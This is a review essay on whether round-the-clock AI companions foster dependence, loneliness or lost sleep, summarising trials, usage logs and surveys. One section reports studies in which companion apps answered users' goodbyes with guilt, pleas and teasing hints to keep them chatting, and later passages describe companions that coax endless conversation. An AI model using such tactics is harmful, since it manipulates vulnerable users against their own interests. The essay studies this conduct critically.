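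At the end, participants could take extra time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The researchers treated this as a behavioural sign of attachment, and those who said goodbye had reported more sadness when conversations ended (66 points against 36). But people are polite to machines, so some would probably have said goodbye after a single conversation.

Kirk and colleagues ran another trial, in which 1,506 people talked to the AI once and answered questions a month later. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. A single conversation with relationship-seeking AI had no significant effect on people's later interest in AI companionship. This is as close as any of these trials comes to comparing rationed contact with frequent contact, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. Random assignment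 would have let them measure the effect of the number of conversations, but not the effect of the hours when the AI was available.

### Hours and limits

These trials randomized whether people had a chatbot, what kind it was, or how it behaved, but none randomized the hours when people could reach it, whether they had a daily cap, or whether the companion ended each session.

The experiments are also limited by their choice of outcomes. A direct effect of constant availability is most plausible for sleep, yet none of these teams made sleep a main outcome. Zhao and colleagues learned where some people turned when AI was unavailable, but their participants mostly wanted practical help. Nobody has recorded what companion users do when they are upset and can't reach their companion, so the enabling reading remains untested.

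The trials mostly recruited students and members of the general public, few of whom would have had nobody else to talk to. An average result from a similar sample would therefore not establish whether closing hours are safe for isolated people.

### Reply speed

Researchers have at least varied how quickly chatbots reply. In *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience*, Wang and Lo (2025) randomly assigned 160 people in Taiwan to a chatbot that answered either within a tenth of a second or after a random delay of 10 to 60 seconds. Participants talked to it for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, then rated how satisfied they were and how much they intended to use it.

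Intention to use the chatbot averaged 4.58 on a seven-point scale with instant replies and 3.95 with delayed ones. Part of the gap arose because younger adults gave lower ratings in general and more of them had delayed replies. Giving the two age groups equal weight reduces the gap from 0.63 to about 0.5.

| Rating out of 7 | Instant replies | Delayed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults: intention to use | 4.33 | 3.43 |
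| Older adults: intention to use | 4.73 | 4.64 |
| Younger adults: satisfaction | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Older adults: satisfaction | 3.89 | 4.20 |

Delays put younger adults off but made little difference to how much older adults intended to use the chatbot. The age difference was statistically significant for satisfaction but not quite for intention. For younger people, the result fits learning theory's prediction that a late reward weakens a habit. It also suggests that slowing a companion down would be a poor way to limit use among older people, who may find the pace more comfortable.

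None of this is evidence about dependence. Wang and Lo did not measure dependence, loneliness or contact with other people, and people's intentions after five days are a weak guide to habit. The chatbot was also an unusual companion, since four characters with different personalities, one of them negative, answered every message. A delay of up to a minute is hardly long enough for a user to call a friend or fall asleep. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports an experiment with even shorter waits, of 1.5 to 6.5 seconds, on how people perceive virtual characters and whether conversational fillers make the wait more tolerable.

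### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companions try to stop the user from leaving, which is separate from constant availability. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps for this behavior, with 200 conversations on each. An AI model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

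On five of the apps, 37% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. These replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, claimed the companion would be hurt, or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. Its makers advertise it as a "24/7 Wellness Buddy", so a companion can be available at all hours without manipulating users into staying.

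To measure how the reply to a goodbye affects users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received a randomly assigned reply and could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
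| A hint that there was one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| A protest that the user was leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea not to be left | 42 | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer, but only by 26 to 82 seconds on average. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages, as people wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied to the manipulation. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely.

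A further experiment, with 1,160 people, is unusual because it randomly varied session length. Participants talked to the companion for 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, then received either a neutral farewell or the hint. People were no slower to leave after the longer conversation, and the hint worked equally well after both. If long sessions make a companion harder to leave, the effect must take more than 15 minutes to appear or require a closer relationship than strangers can form in that time.

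Companies may have little commercial reason to drop the hint, the most effective tactic. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people a goodbye and the chatbot's reply. The arm-grabbing message raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale, while the hint left that intention at 43, no different from a neutral reply.

Farewell tactics can only work on people who say goodbye, and many just close the app. In three sets of real conversations, 12% to 23% of the conversations included a farewell, though the share was higher in long ones. Companions can also keep a conversation going before the user tries to end it. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that ended every message with another question. After cheering a user up, one companion asked him to tell it more and added, "I've got all the time for you." If the multiplier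 reading is right, constant availability makes such coaxing more powerful.

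## Usage records and users' own accounts

Only a minority of regular companion users seem to talk to their companions every day, and a small group of heavy users accounts for much of the emotional conversation on ChatGPT. Company records and surveys show how people behave when no researcher sets their schedule. In forum posts and interviews, users describe what they believe constant availability does to them, though researchers found many of these accounts by searching for people with problems.

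### What people discuss at night

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, examined how use of Copilot, the company's general assistant, changes through the day. The researchers analysed 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025, randomly sampling about 144,000 a day and excluding business and educational accounts. They used software to label each conversation with a topic and a purpose.

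On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour. On desktop computers, work and careers ranked first between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Religion and philosophy rose in the ranking during the night and stayed higher until dawn. The researchers suggest that people may take such questions to AI at night because nobody else is awake.

However, they published rankings of topics rather than the number of conversations at each hour, and a topic can rise in a ranking while fewer people discuss it. Suppose Copilot had 1,000 conversations between 2 and 3 p.m., 20 of them about philosophy, and 100 between 2 and 3 a.m., 6 of them about philosophy. Philosophy's share would triple from 2% to 6%, but the number of conversations about it would fall by 70%. The rankings therefore show that night-time users have different interests, but not how much people use Copilot at night.

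Usage records are also weak evidence of companionship. In a summary for Microsoft's website, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) call Copilot "a vital companion for life's big and small moments". But people on phones most often used it to look up health information, which they also do with search engines. Microsoft's advice category combines emotional support with feedback and brainstorming, so it can't show how many people wanted comfort.

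### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for emotional use more directly. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find signs such as loneliness, affection or requests for support. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use.

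To find heavy users, the researchers identified the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on a given day. They repeated this and kept everyone who had already qualified, so the group grew. The most detailed analysis covered about 6,000 of these people, who held more than 80% of their conversations in English.

Most of these heavy users rarely or never showed any particular emotional sign. Only about the top tenth showed signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers had selected for heavy use, so emotional use is presumably even rarer among ordinary users.

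The records also show how people's use changed over up to three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the share of conversations with emotional signs mostly stayed level or fell, though it rose for a small group. This is some evidence against the idea that constant availability steadily draws most heavy users into more emotional use. But many of them may have formed their habits before the study began. They also entered the study on a day of unusually heavy use, which may have been a bad day for some, so a later fall could be a return to normal. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the increases came from ChatGPT's behaviour or from events in users' lives.

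They also received 4,076 replies to a survey. Heavy users were slightly more likely than a random sample of voice users to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who never used the site. The researchers tracked changes daily rather than hourly, so the study doesn't show whether emotional conversations cluster at night.

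### Minutes per day

People may spend much longer on dedicated companion apps, but the published figures are hard to compare. In ABC News' *APS discusses AI chatbot companions with ABC*, Chai's chief executive, William Beauchamp, says people use his app for an average of 89 minutes a day. That is more than ten hours a week, over three times the minimum that Manoli and colleagues set for their heavy users. The article gives no method for calculating the average.

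A survey of 404 regular companion users suggests much lighter use. According to MIT Media Lab's *Supportive? Addictive? Abusive?*, 15% of them used a companion every day and 42% a few times a week. More than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour.

Both sets of figures could be accurate. The invented example below has 100 users who match the survey's frequencies, with the remaining 43 using the app once a week.

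| Number of users | Days of use per week | Minutes on each day of use | Total minutes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 180 | 18,900 |
| 42 | 3 | 40 | 5,040 |
| 43 | 1 | 10 | 430 |

Together, the 100 users spend 24,370 minutes a week on the app. That averages 35 minutes a day per user, or 89 minutes if the company counts only the people who open the app on a given day. The median user spends about 17 minutes a day. Nearly all the sessions could still last less than an hour if the daily users split their three hours into several conversations.

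Nothing shows that Chai calculated its figure this way. The two sources may also differ because people underestimate their own use, because a company counts time when the app is open but idle, or because Chai attracts heavier users than other apps. A company has a commercial reason to quote its most impressive average.

Long hours don't establish problematic use. ABC News interviewed Alaina Winters, a retired professor who talks to her Replika companion, Lucas, for two hours a day. She signed up 13 months after her wife died. She says Lucas has widened her social circle because researchers now want to interview her and people write to her about her blog.

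### Night use and sleep

No maker of a companion app or mental health chatbot appears to have published usage data by time of day. The available evidence on sleep comes from users' remarks and from collections of bad experiences. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), for example, one user admits spending too much time at night talking to a character "when I should be asleep".

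*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers more serious cases. It includes 185 reports of harm, about half from users and half from other people. Loss of sleep appeared in 29 reports (16%) and intensive use in 42 (23%). Intensive use meant using a chatbot for most waking hours, or repeatedly having sessions that lasted at least eight hours or went on overnight.

These percentages don't show how often ordinary users lose sleep, because every report concerned someone who had apparently come to harm. It is also unclear whether chatbot use caused the sleep loss or followed from it. Sixteen of the reports described mania, a state of abnormally high energy in which people often sleep very little. Someone in that state may talk to a chatbot all night because they are already awake, although the conversation could then keep them up longer or make the episode worse.

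Teenagers describe lost sleep in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), the full account of the Drexel study of 318 posts. One teenager spent whole days in bed absorbed in stories with Character.AI's bots, skipping meals and sleeping badly. Another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, nearly 13 hours a day. Such long use leaves little time for sleep, but the posts seldom make clear whether teenagers lose sleep because a companion is available at 3 a.m. or because a conversation begun at 9 p.m. never has to end.

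A third teenager stayed awake for the opposite reason. An update was coming, and they feared that a companion they loved would be gone by morning. Knowing that the companion would still be there the next day might have let them sleep more.

### What users value about availability

Users who like their companions often say they can reach them without having to consider anyone else. Manoli and colleagues conclude that their heavy users saw chatbots as a complement to human relationships, with benefits of their own. They recruited users through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and through Facebook, Reddit and Discord groups. Survey respondents could then volunteer for an interview. Everyone had used Replika or ChatGPT for at least a month, so the study left out people who soon gave up on a chatbot and may have cared little about its availability.

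*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* gives a less favourable account. Its 16 participants had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Chen and Hiniker recruited them on social media, partly by writing to people who had posted about their experiences. The researchers identify the companion's constant presence as one of three features that encourage co-dependency, along with asking the user for care and coaxing them to keep talking. Thirteen participants also shared extracts from their chats, so the study did not rely entirely on memory. But because all the participants had romantic relationships with companions, the researchers could not tell whether the same availability would have the same effect on people who kept their distance.

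A second, much larger Drexel study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. The researchers used keywords to find posts about attachment, distress and overuse, then used an AI model to pick out those likely to concern teenagers. They analysed quotations from 3,930 posts, about 40% of which contributed to a theme they call "AI as the Always Available Emotional Entry Point".

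For some teenagers, availability meant not having to ask permission. One valued getting support when they needed it instead of waiting for an appointment or for another person to be free. Unlike an adult, a teenager may have to tell a parent that something is wrong before getting help from a counsellor. A companion available only during school hours could also remove that obstacle, so part of what these users value is privacy and independence rather than round-the-clock access.

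Other posts describe problems. One user found that real people now struggled to meet the expectations a chatbot had set. Another was using a companion almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. A third woke to find the site down and had a panic attack. That reaction is a sign of emotional dependence, though one post can't show how common it is.

The 40% figure covers a theme that combines constant availability with anonymity and freedom from judgement, so it is not a count of people who mentioned availability. The researchers also told the AI model to prioritise passages about dependence, distress and the replacement of human support. They had already used similar keywords to choose the posts, so problems were bound to feature heavily.

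### The "AI Genie"

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, propose a broader explanation for compulsive use. They think people become dependent because chatbots let them have "exactly anything" they want with minimal effort. Users can get a practically unlimited supply of responses, tailored to their wishes, just by typing a request.

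Constant availability is part of the appeal of AI companions, which would be less tempting if people could use them only at certain hours. But much of the appeal lies in users' control over the content, whereas viewers of all-night television can't change the plot.

The team searched Google for Reddit discussions of AI chatbots and addiction, then used software to rank the posts in each community by relevance. They also collected popular comments. From 794 posts and comments, they kept 334 in which people described their own addictive use. They could assign 224 of these to one of three types:

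- Escapist Roleplay (125 entries), in which users become absorbed in fictional worlds and characters
- Pseudosocial Companion (86), in which users become attached to a chatbot as a friend, relative or partner
- Epistemic Rabbit Hole (13), in which users compulsively ask one question after another

Availability may matter in different ways to each type of user. A person in the Epistemic Rabbit Hole group wants the next answer at once, and one user felt anxious about going back to Google because blog posts take so long to reach the point. Somebody absorbed in roleplay may care more about the endless supply of new plots than about how quickly each reply arrives. A lonely person may mainly want the same companion to be there each evening.

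The study can't measure these differences because the researchers didn't treat constant availability as a separate feature in their summary of the three types. One user enjoyed having somebody there "24/7" and getting endless compliments. Shen and colleagues use this as an example of agreeableness, which they identified in 13 Pseudosocial Companion entries. They linked instant feedback to only two Epistemic Rabbit Hole entries. People rarely think to mention something that every chatbot offers, so these low counts don't show that speed is unimportant.

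Users' attempts to stop offer a better clue. In 28 entries about breaking the habit, often by deleting the app or account, users called it helpful in 13 and unhelpful in 15. People with the roleplay type called hobbies or other creative outlets helpful in 18 of 19 entries. All four entries about making real connections from people with the Pseudosocial Companion type were positive, and all three from people with the roleplay type were negative.

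These results fit the enabling reading of constant availability, in which the underlying need persists when access stops. Writing stories may meet a need for fantasy that deleting an app leaves unmet. But the numbers are tiny, and people who had found a satisfying hobby may have been less dependent to begin with. Deleting an app also restricts access only weakly, because a user can reinstall it within minutes, and several did.

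### The dispute over "addiction"

Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour is an addiction. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) notes that AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis, but Shen and colleagues argue that their entries are evidence of a distinct behavioural problem. Some people could not cut down, felt distressed when they tried, and neglected work or study. One described chest pain when doing anything other than chatting. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also favour treating heavy emotional use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis.

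Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux question the idea of ChatGPT addiction in *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025). Shen and colleagues summarise the critics' objection as a lack of evidence that people suffer negative consequences or become less able to function. Critics also worry about treating ordinary enthusiasm as an illness. Shen and colleagues accept that danger but reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed also does harm.

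The Reddit studies answer part of the objection. A few credible accounts of missed classes and failed attempts to quit are enough to show that some people have serious trouble, even if the sample isn't representative. Some commercial providers already treat such trouble as an addiction. UKAT offers rehab programmes for compulsive AI use, although its page *What Is AI Addiction?* lists the "AIholic" paper among its sources.

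Showing that a distinct disorder exists is harder. Shen and colleagues searched for people who used words such as "addiction", then compared their accounts with the standard signs of addiction. This method made a good match likely, because people who call themselves addicts tend to describe their experience in terms of those signs. Even so, only 197 of the 334 entries contained any symptom. Preoccupation with the chatbot appeared in 55% of those 197, relapse in 23% and withdrawal in 19%.

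Some of the Drexel team's categories were also too broad. They counted 22 posts by teenagers upset about updates to Character.AI as signs of withdrawal, though people get annoyed when a company changes any product they like. Only five of the 318 posts described needing to use chatbots more and more. The team themselves prefer the word "overreliance".

Clinicians would need more information than a post normally contains to make a diagnosis. For gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization recognises, they look for impaired control over gaming, growing priority given to it over other activities, and continued gaming despite harm, typically over 12 months. A post written after one bad week can't establish that history or rule out depression or another condition that might explain both the distress and the hours of chat.

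*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that questionnaires adapted from other addictions may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT and a widower who can't get through an evening without his AI companion could get similar scores. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews possible causes, including instant reinforcement and emotional attachment, but doesn't propose a formal diagnosis. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review of problematic AI use, describes research that treats a feeling of "incompleteness" without AI as a sign of emotional attachment. It concludes that the field is fragmented and needs clearer definitions, scales designed for AI, and more longitudinal and experimental studies.

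Attachment requires more than fondness or frequent use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a Harvard article, lists its signs as wanting to stay close to the companion, distress at separation, turning to it for comfort (a "safe haven") and drawing confidence from it (a "secure base"). Forum posts contain many examples of the first three. Few posts about overuse describe a secure base, perhaps because people whose companions make them more confident have less reason to ask strangers for help.

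The effect of constant availability could depend on whether users are addicted or attached. If they were hooked on instant conversation at any hour, another companion with the same access should satisfy them fairly well, but it should not if they were attached to one particular companion. In six of the Drexel posts, users described trying similar sites after changes to Character.AI, and one teenager regretted having to leave behind the bot they cared about most. Six posts are far too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that these users wanted more than availability.

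*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, proposes studying this difference by testing whether difficulty adapting to the loss or change of a particular AI relationship predicts lasting distress better than general dependence on AI does. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome. If it proved correct, total hours of use would be a poor guide to who was at risk.

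### What a late-night conversation replaces

Records of when people chat with a companion don't show what they would have done otherwise. Suppose three users each chat from 2:00 to 2:40 on the same night. One would otherwise have woken her sister to talk, so the chat replaced human contact. Another would have been asleep, so he lost 40 minutes of sleep. The third would have lain awake worrying, so the chat may have provided support that was not otherwise available.

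Such records would show that people want to talk at hours when most of their friends are asleep. They could also show whether the same people return every night, which a sample of separate conversations like Microsoft's cannot. But a nightly habit is ambiguous, since the users might be night-shift workers on break.

Asking users would help, but they may not know what they would have done if the companion had been unavailable. A woman who thinks she would have called her sister might have decided at the last moment not to wake her. Forum posts are less useful for estimating how often each outcome occurs, because someone whose late conversation replaced half an hour of lying awake has little reason to post about it.

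With users' consent, researchers could combine chat records with data from sleep trackers and phone calls. They would probably find that people sleep less on nights when they use a companion, but a bad night could cause both. An unexpected overnight outage would be more informative because it would interrupt access whether or not users were having a bad night. Researchers could then count how many regular night-time users slept, called somebody, opened another chatbot or simply stayed awake.

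## Surveys of loneliness, human contact and help-seeking

Lonely people seem somewhat more likely than others to turn to chatbots for company. Two surveys that followed people for about a year link such use to slightly more isolation or slightly less time with others, but some one-off surveys suggest that isolated people benefit the most. Nearly everyone in these surveys could reach a chatbot at any hour, so the surveys can't measure the effect of availability separately.

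### Loneliness before and after chatbot use

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the UBC texting trial, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they report that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. They also report that people whose social use of chatbots increased tended to feel more isolated in the following survey.

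The second result depended on the measure. Folk and Dunn found it using a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of how socially connected people felt, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that a feeling of isolation can change within months, while people's sense of their place among others is more stable. The difference could also be due to chance, since Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and a single question is a fairly noisy measure.

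*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a sample of 2,149 people with an average age of 40, of whom 979 completed all four surveys. In any one survey, 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people may never have thought of a chatbot as a companion.

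Knowing which change came first helps, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Suppose a man and his closest friend start to lose touch in January. By May he talks to a chatbot more, and by September he feels more isolated. His survey answers would show chatbot use followed by isolation even if the chatbot had made no difference. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent, and found that these did not predict more chatbot use. That makes sudden upheavals an unlikely explanation, but a fading friendship would probably not count as a major event.

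Folk and Dunn suspect that people turn to chatbots partly because they are always available, and that these easy conversations crowd out more rewarding ones. They measured how often people used chatbots, so they couldn't test whether availability was a reason. But average social use did not change significantly during the year, and it should have risen if constant availability steadily led most people to use chatbots more.

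### Time spent with other people

Folk and Dunn measured how people felt about their social lives. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, also asked how much time people spent with others in person. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later.

People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and to confide in them more a year later. But 108 of the 439 people had stopped using the chatbots altogether, although they were just as available.

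At the follow-up, people whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with well-being about 0.15 standard deviations higher. If chatbot use lowers well-being by reducing human contact, multiplying these figures puts the effect at between 0.02 and 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small for most people to notice.

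The researchers interpret this as displacement. However, they asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, along with chatbot use and well-being, so people may have talked to chatbots because they already had less company. Zhao and colleagues' trial, which blocked AI assistants, provides some independent support for displacement, though its participants had mostly used AI for practical tasks.

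The follow-up also lost 63% of the original participants, mainly because many had left the recruitment site, Prolific. People who had used the chatbots intensively were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but only for differences they had measured.

People were speaking less before today's AI companions existed. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, in which Valeria Pfeifer and a colleague found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, a total decline of 28%. Researchers who only compare social contact before and after companions became popular could easily blame companions for this older trend.

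### How selection could produce the same pattern

The best-known survey of companion users is an earlier one by the same Stanford group. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues analysed answers from 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom also donated their chats, in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). The sample probably overlaps with the first wave of the follow-up, since the researchers recruited on the same site, using the same criteria, during some of the same months, so the two surveys should not count as independent evidence.

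In the survey, 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. They scored 0.48 points lower than other participants on well-being, which was the average of six questions about satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots more intensively or confided in them more.

Selection alone could produce a gap of that size. In the invented example below, chatbots have no effect on anyone, but unhappy people are more likely to want them for companionship.

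| Group | Number of people | Well-being | Mainly want companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 800 | 5.0 | 60 |
| Unhappy | 200 | 3.5 | 58 |

The 118 people who mainly want companionship make up 11.8% of the total, as in the real survey. Their average well-being is 4.26, because nearly half of them were unhappy to begin with. The other 882 average 4.76. A researcher would find a gap of half a point even though no chatbot had harmed or helped anybody.

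Zhang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the chatbots, but not for how happy they were before they started. The gap was 0.48 when the researchers also adjusted for intensity of use, but 0.22 when they adjusted for the size of people's social networks instead. They acknowledge that the link may run the other way, with unhappiness making people keener on a chatbot's company and leading them to use it more.

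Selection would require isolated or unhappy people to prefer AI companions. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes the evidence for this as mixed, with some researchers finding little or no direct link between a lack of social contact and companion use. In the Character.AI survey, people whose social networks were one standard deviation smaller were only about three percentage points more likely to name companionship as their main use. Single people were slightly less likely to name it than people with partners. But network size is a poor measure of unhappiness, so these results don't rule out selection.

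Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, which seems to contradict the finding about companionship. But according to the survey's published supplement, only one of the seven items measuring intensity was about time per day. Others were about whether people were proud to tell others that they used the chatbots, or would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available. Cheerful, enthusiastic people may score highly on such items without spending long in the app. The results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a company capped daily use.

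### Whether isolated people gain more

In the Character.AI survey's regression results, intense use was associated with higher well-being on average, and the association was stronger among people with small social networks. People whose main use was companionship had lower well-being, and network size made no clear difference to that gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own account of the survey, contradicts the results on intense use by reporting that it was associated with poor well-being among people with small networks.

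In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. The 168 who had used AI in the past three months for company or reassurance, or to express feelings, were less lonely than the others. The difference was larger among people with few human ties.

The table compares the two surveys. In the Guangzhou survey, "few" and "many" mean the lower and upper quartiles of human connectedness. In the Character.AI survey, they mean one standard deviation below and above the average network size, and the values are calculated from the published coefficients.

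| Human ties | Loneliness of companion users compared with others, on a scale of 3 to 9 (Chen and colleagues) | Well-being for each standard deviation of intensity (Zhang and colleagues) | Well-being when companionship is the main use (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | −1.61 | +0.36 | −0.29 |
| Average | −1.14 | +0.25 | −0.22 |
| Many | −0.67 | +0.14 | −0.15 |

The differences within the last column are small enough to be due to chance. The gap was no smaller among people with few ties, as would be expected if companions made up for a lack of friends. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

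The surveys' results may differ partly because the researchers compared different groups. Chen and colleagues compared companion users with people who did not use AI for company. Zhang and colleagues compared Character.AI users who wanted companionship with those who used it mainly for fun or out of curiosity. A lonely person with an AI companion could be better off than a similar person without one and still be unhappier than someone who uses the same app to write fantasy stories.

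The Guangzhou gap is also suspiciously large. At average connectedness it is about 0.7 standard deviations of loneliness, whereas two weeks with a supportive chatbot relieved students' loneliness no more than keeping a journal did. Older people might benefit more than students, but selection probably accounts for some of the difference. For example, 18% of companion users had only primary schooling or less, compared with 31% of the others. Chen and colleagues adjusted for education, health and confidence with smartphones, but not for how lonely people were before they tried AI. They recruited through health centres and community activities, which would tend to miss people who rarely leave home.

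Among the 168 companion users, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI tended to be lonelier. The researchers measured dependence with four statements, including one about feeling unsettled when the usual AI application was unavailable. Each additional point on the five-point dependence scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, even after the researchers adjusted for how often people used AI. Dependence might make people lonelier, or lonelier people might come to depend on AI more.

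In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) found no significant correlation between how often people used companions and how lonely they were in the MIT survey of 404 regular users. Session length did not directly predict loneliness either. Personality, social network size and problematic use were more informative than the amount of use. The researchers sorted users into seven types, some of whom seemed to gain social confidence while others seemed at risk of withdrawing further. Because the study surveyed users only once, it can't show whether companions caused either outcome.

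*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among those who were very lonely. Companions may have helped people who had nobody else, or lonely people with the energy to try something new may already have been doing better than those without it. The association alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

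The most serious claim of benefit comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024), which surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them credited it with preventing a suicide attempt. The survey had no comparison group, and people whom Replika had made worse might have stopped using it before the survey. The students were also recalling their own state of mind, and nobody can know how many would otherwise have made an attempt.

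Even so, the lack of benefit for the average user is not a reason to dismiss 30 such accounts. Even if only a few are accurate, the companion did something very important for those students. The count doesn't measure how much constant availability mattered. Some students may have needed an answer at four in the morning, while others might have been helped just as well by a companion that was unavailable overnight.

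Chen and colleagues describe encouraging results from programmes that use voice assistants, chatbots and social robots with isolated older people, though designs vary widely. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes note that artificial companions can also remind people about social activities and help them communicate with others at a distance. If such a programme reduces loneliness, the reason may be the conversations with a machine or the added contact with other people. Few of these programmes resemble a commercial companion that someone uses alone at night.

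Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating for a starving person who has nothing else. According to the Association for Psychological Science, however, nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people or leave them more isolated.

### Asking AI before asking people

Help-seeking is a separate question from loneliness, because a person with many friends may tell nobody about an eating disorder, and a lonely person may see a therapist every week.

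Many people now take their worries to AI. Bernama's *Half Of Teenage Girls In Japan Use AI For Advice* (2026) reports a Japanese government survey in which 52.4% of teenage girls who used generative AI consulted it about their worries. Among men, the figure was highest for those in their thirties, at 29.1%. These figures don't show whether the girls also told a friend or would otherwise have told one.

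The best evidence of a change in preference comes from the 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which participants had short daily conversations with ChatGPT. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers, at the start and end of the trial, to a question about whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or with AI.

| Assigned topic | Preference for a person | Preference for AI |
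|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Because researchers assigned the topics at random, this is stronger evidence than a survey can give. All three groups had a chatbot to talk to every day, but people who discussed non-personal topics with it hardly changed their preferences about whom to confide in. Having a chatbot available for a month was apparently not enough to change those preferences unless people also tried confiding in it.

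Shi and colleagues think constant availability then strengthens the new preference. Once people find that AI responds well, turning to friends who may be busy, tired or asleep seems like more effort. This is close to the multiplier reading, but the trial didn't test it because no group had restricted access. They also accept that stated preferences may not match behaviour. In the trial, the assigned topic made no significant difference to how much people socialised, so a month of changed preferences did not visibly reduce contact.

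AI can also encourage human contact. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Both groups had access to AI, so the benefit came from how they used it, and it did not require a companion that was available all night.

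People who say in a survey that they went to AI first may have used it in different ways. One woman might describe her panic attacks to a chatbot on Monday, work out what to say and see a doctor on Friday, while another might feel better after each conversation and put off seeing a doctor for a year.

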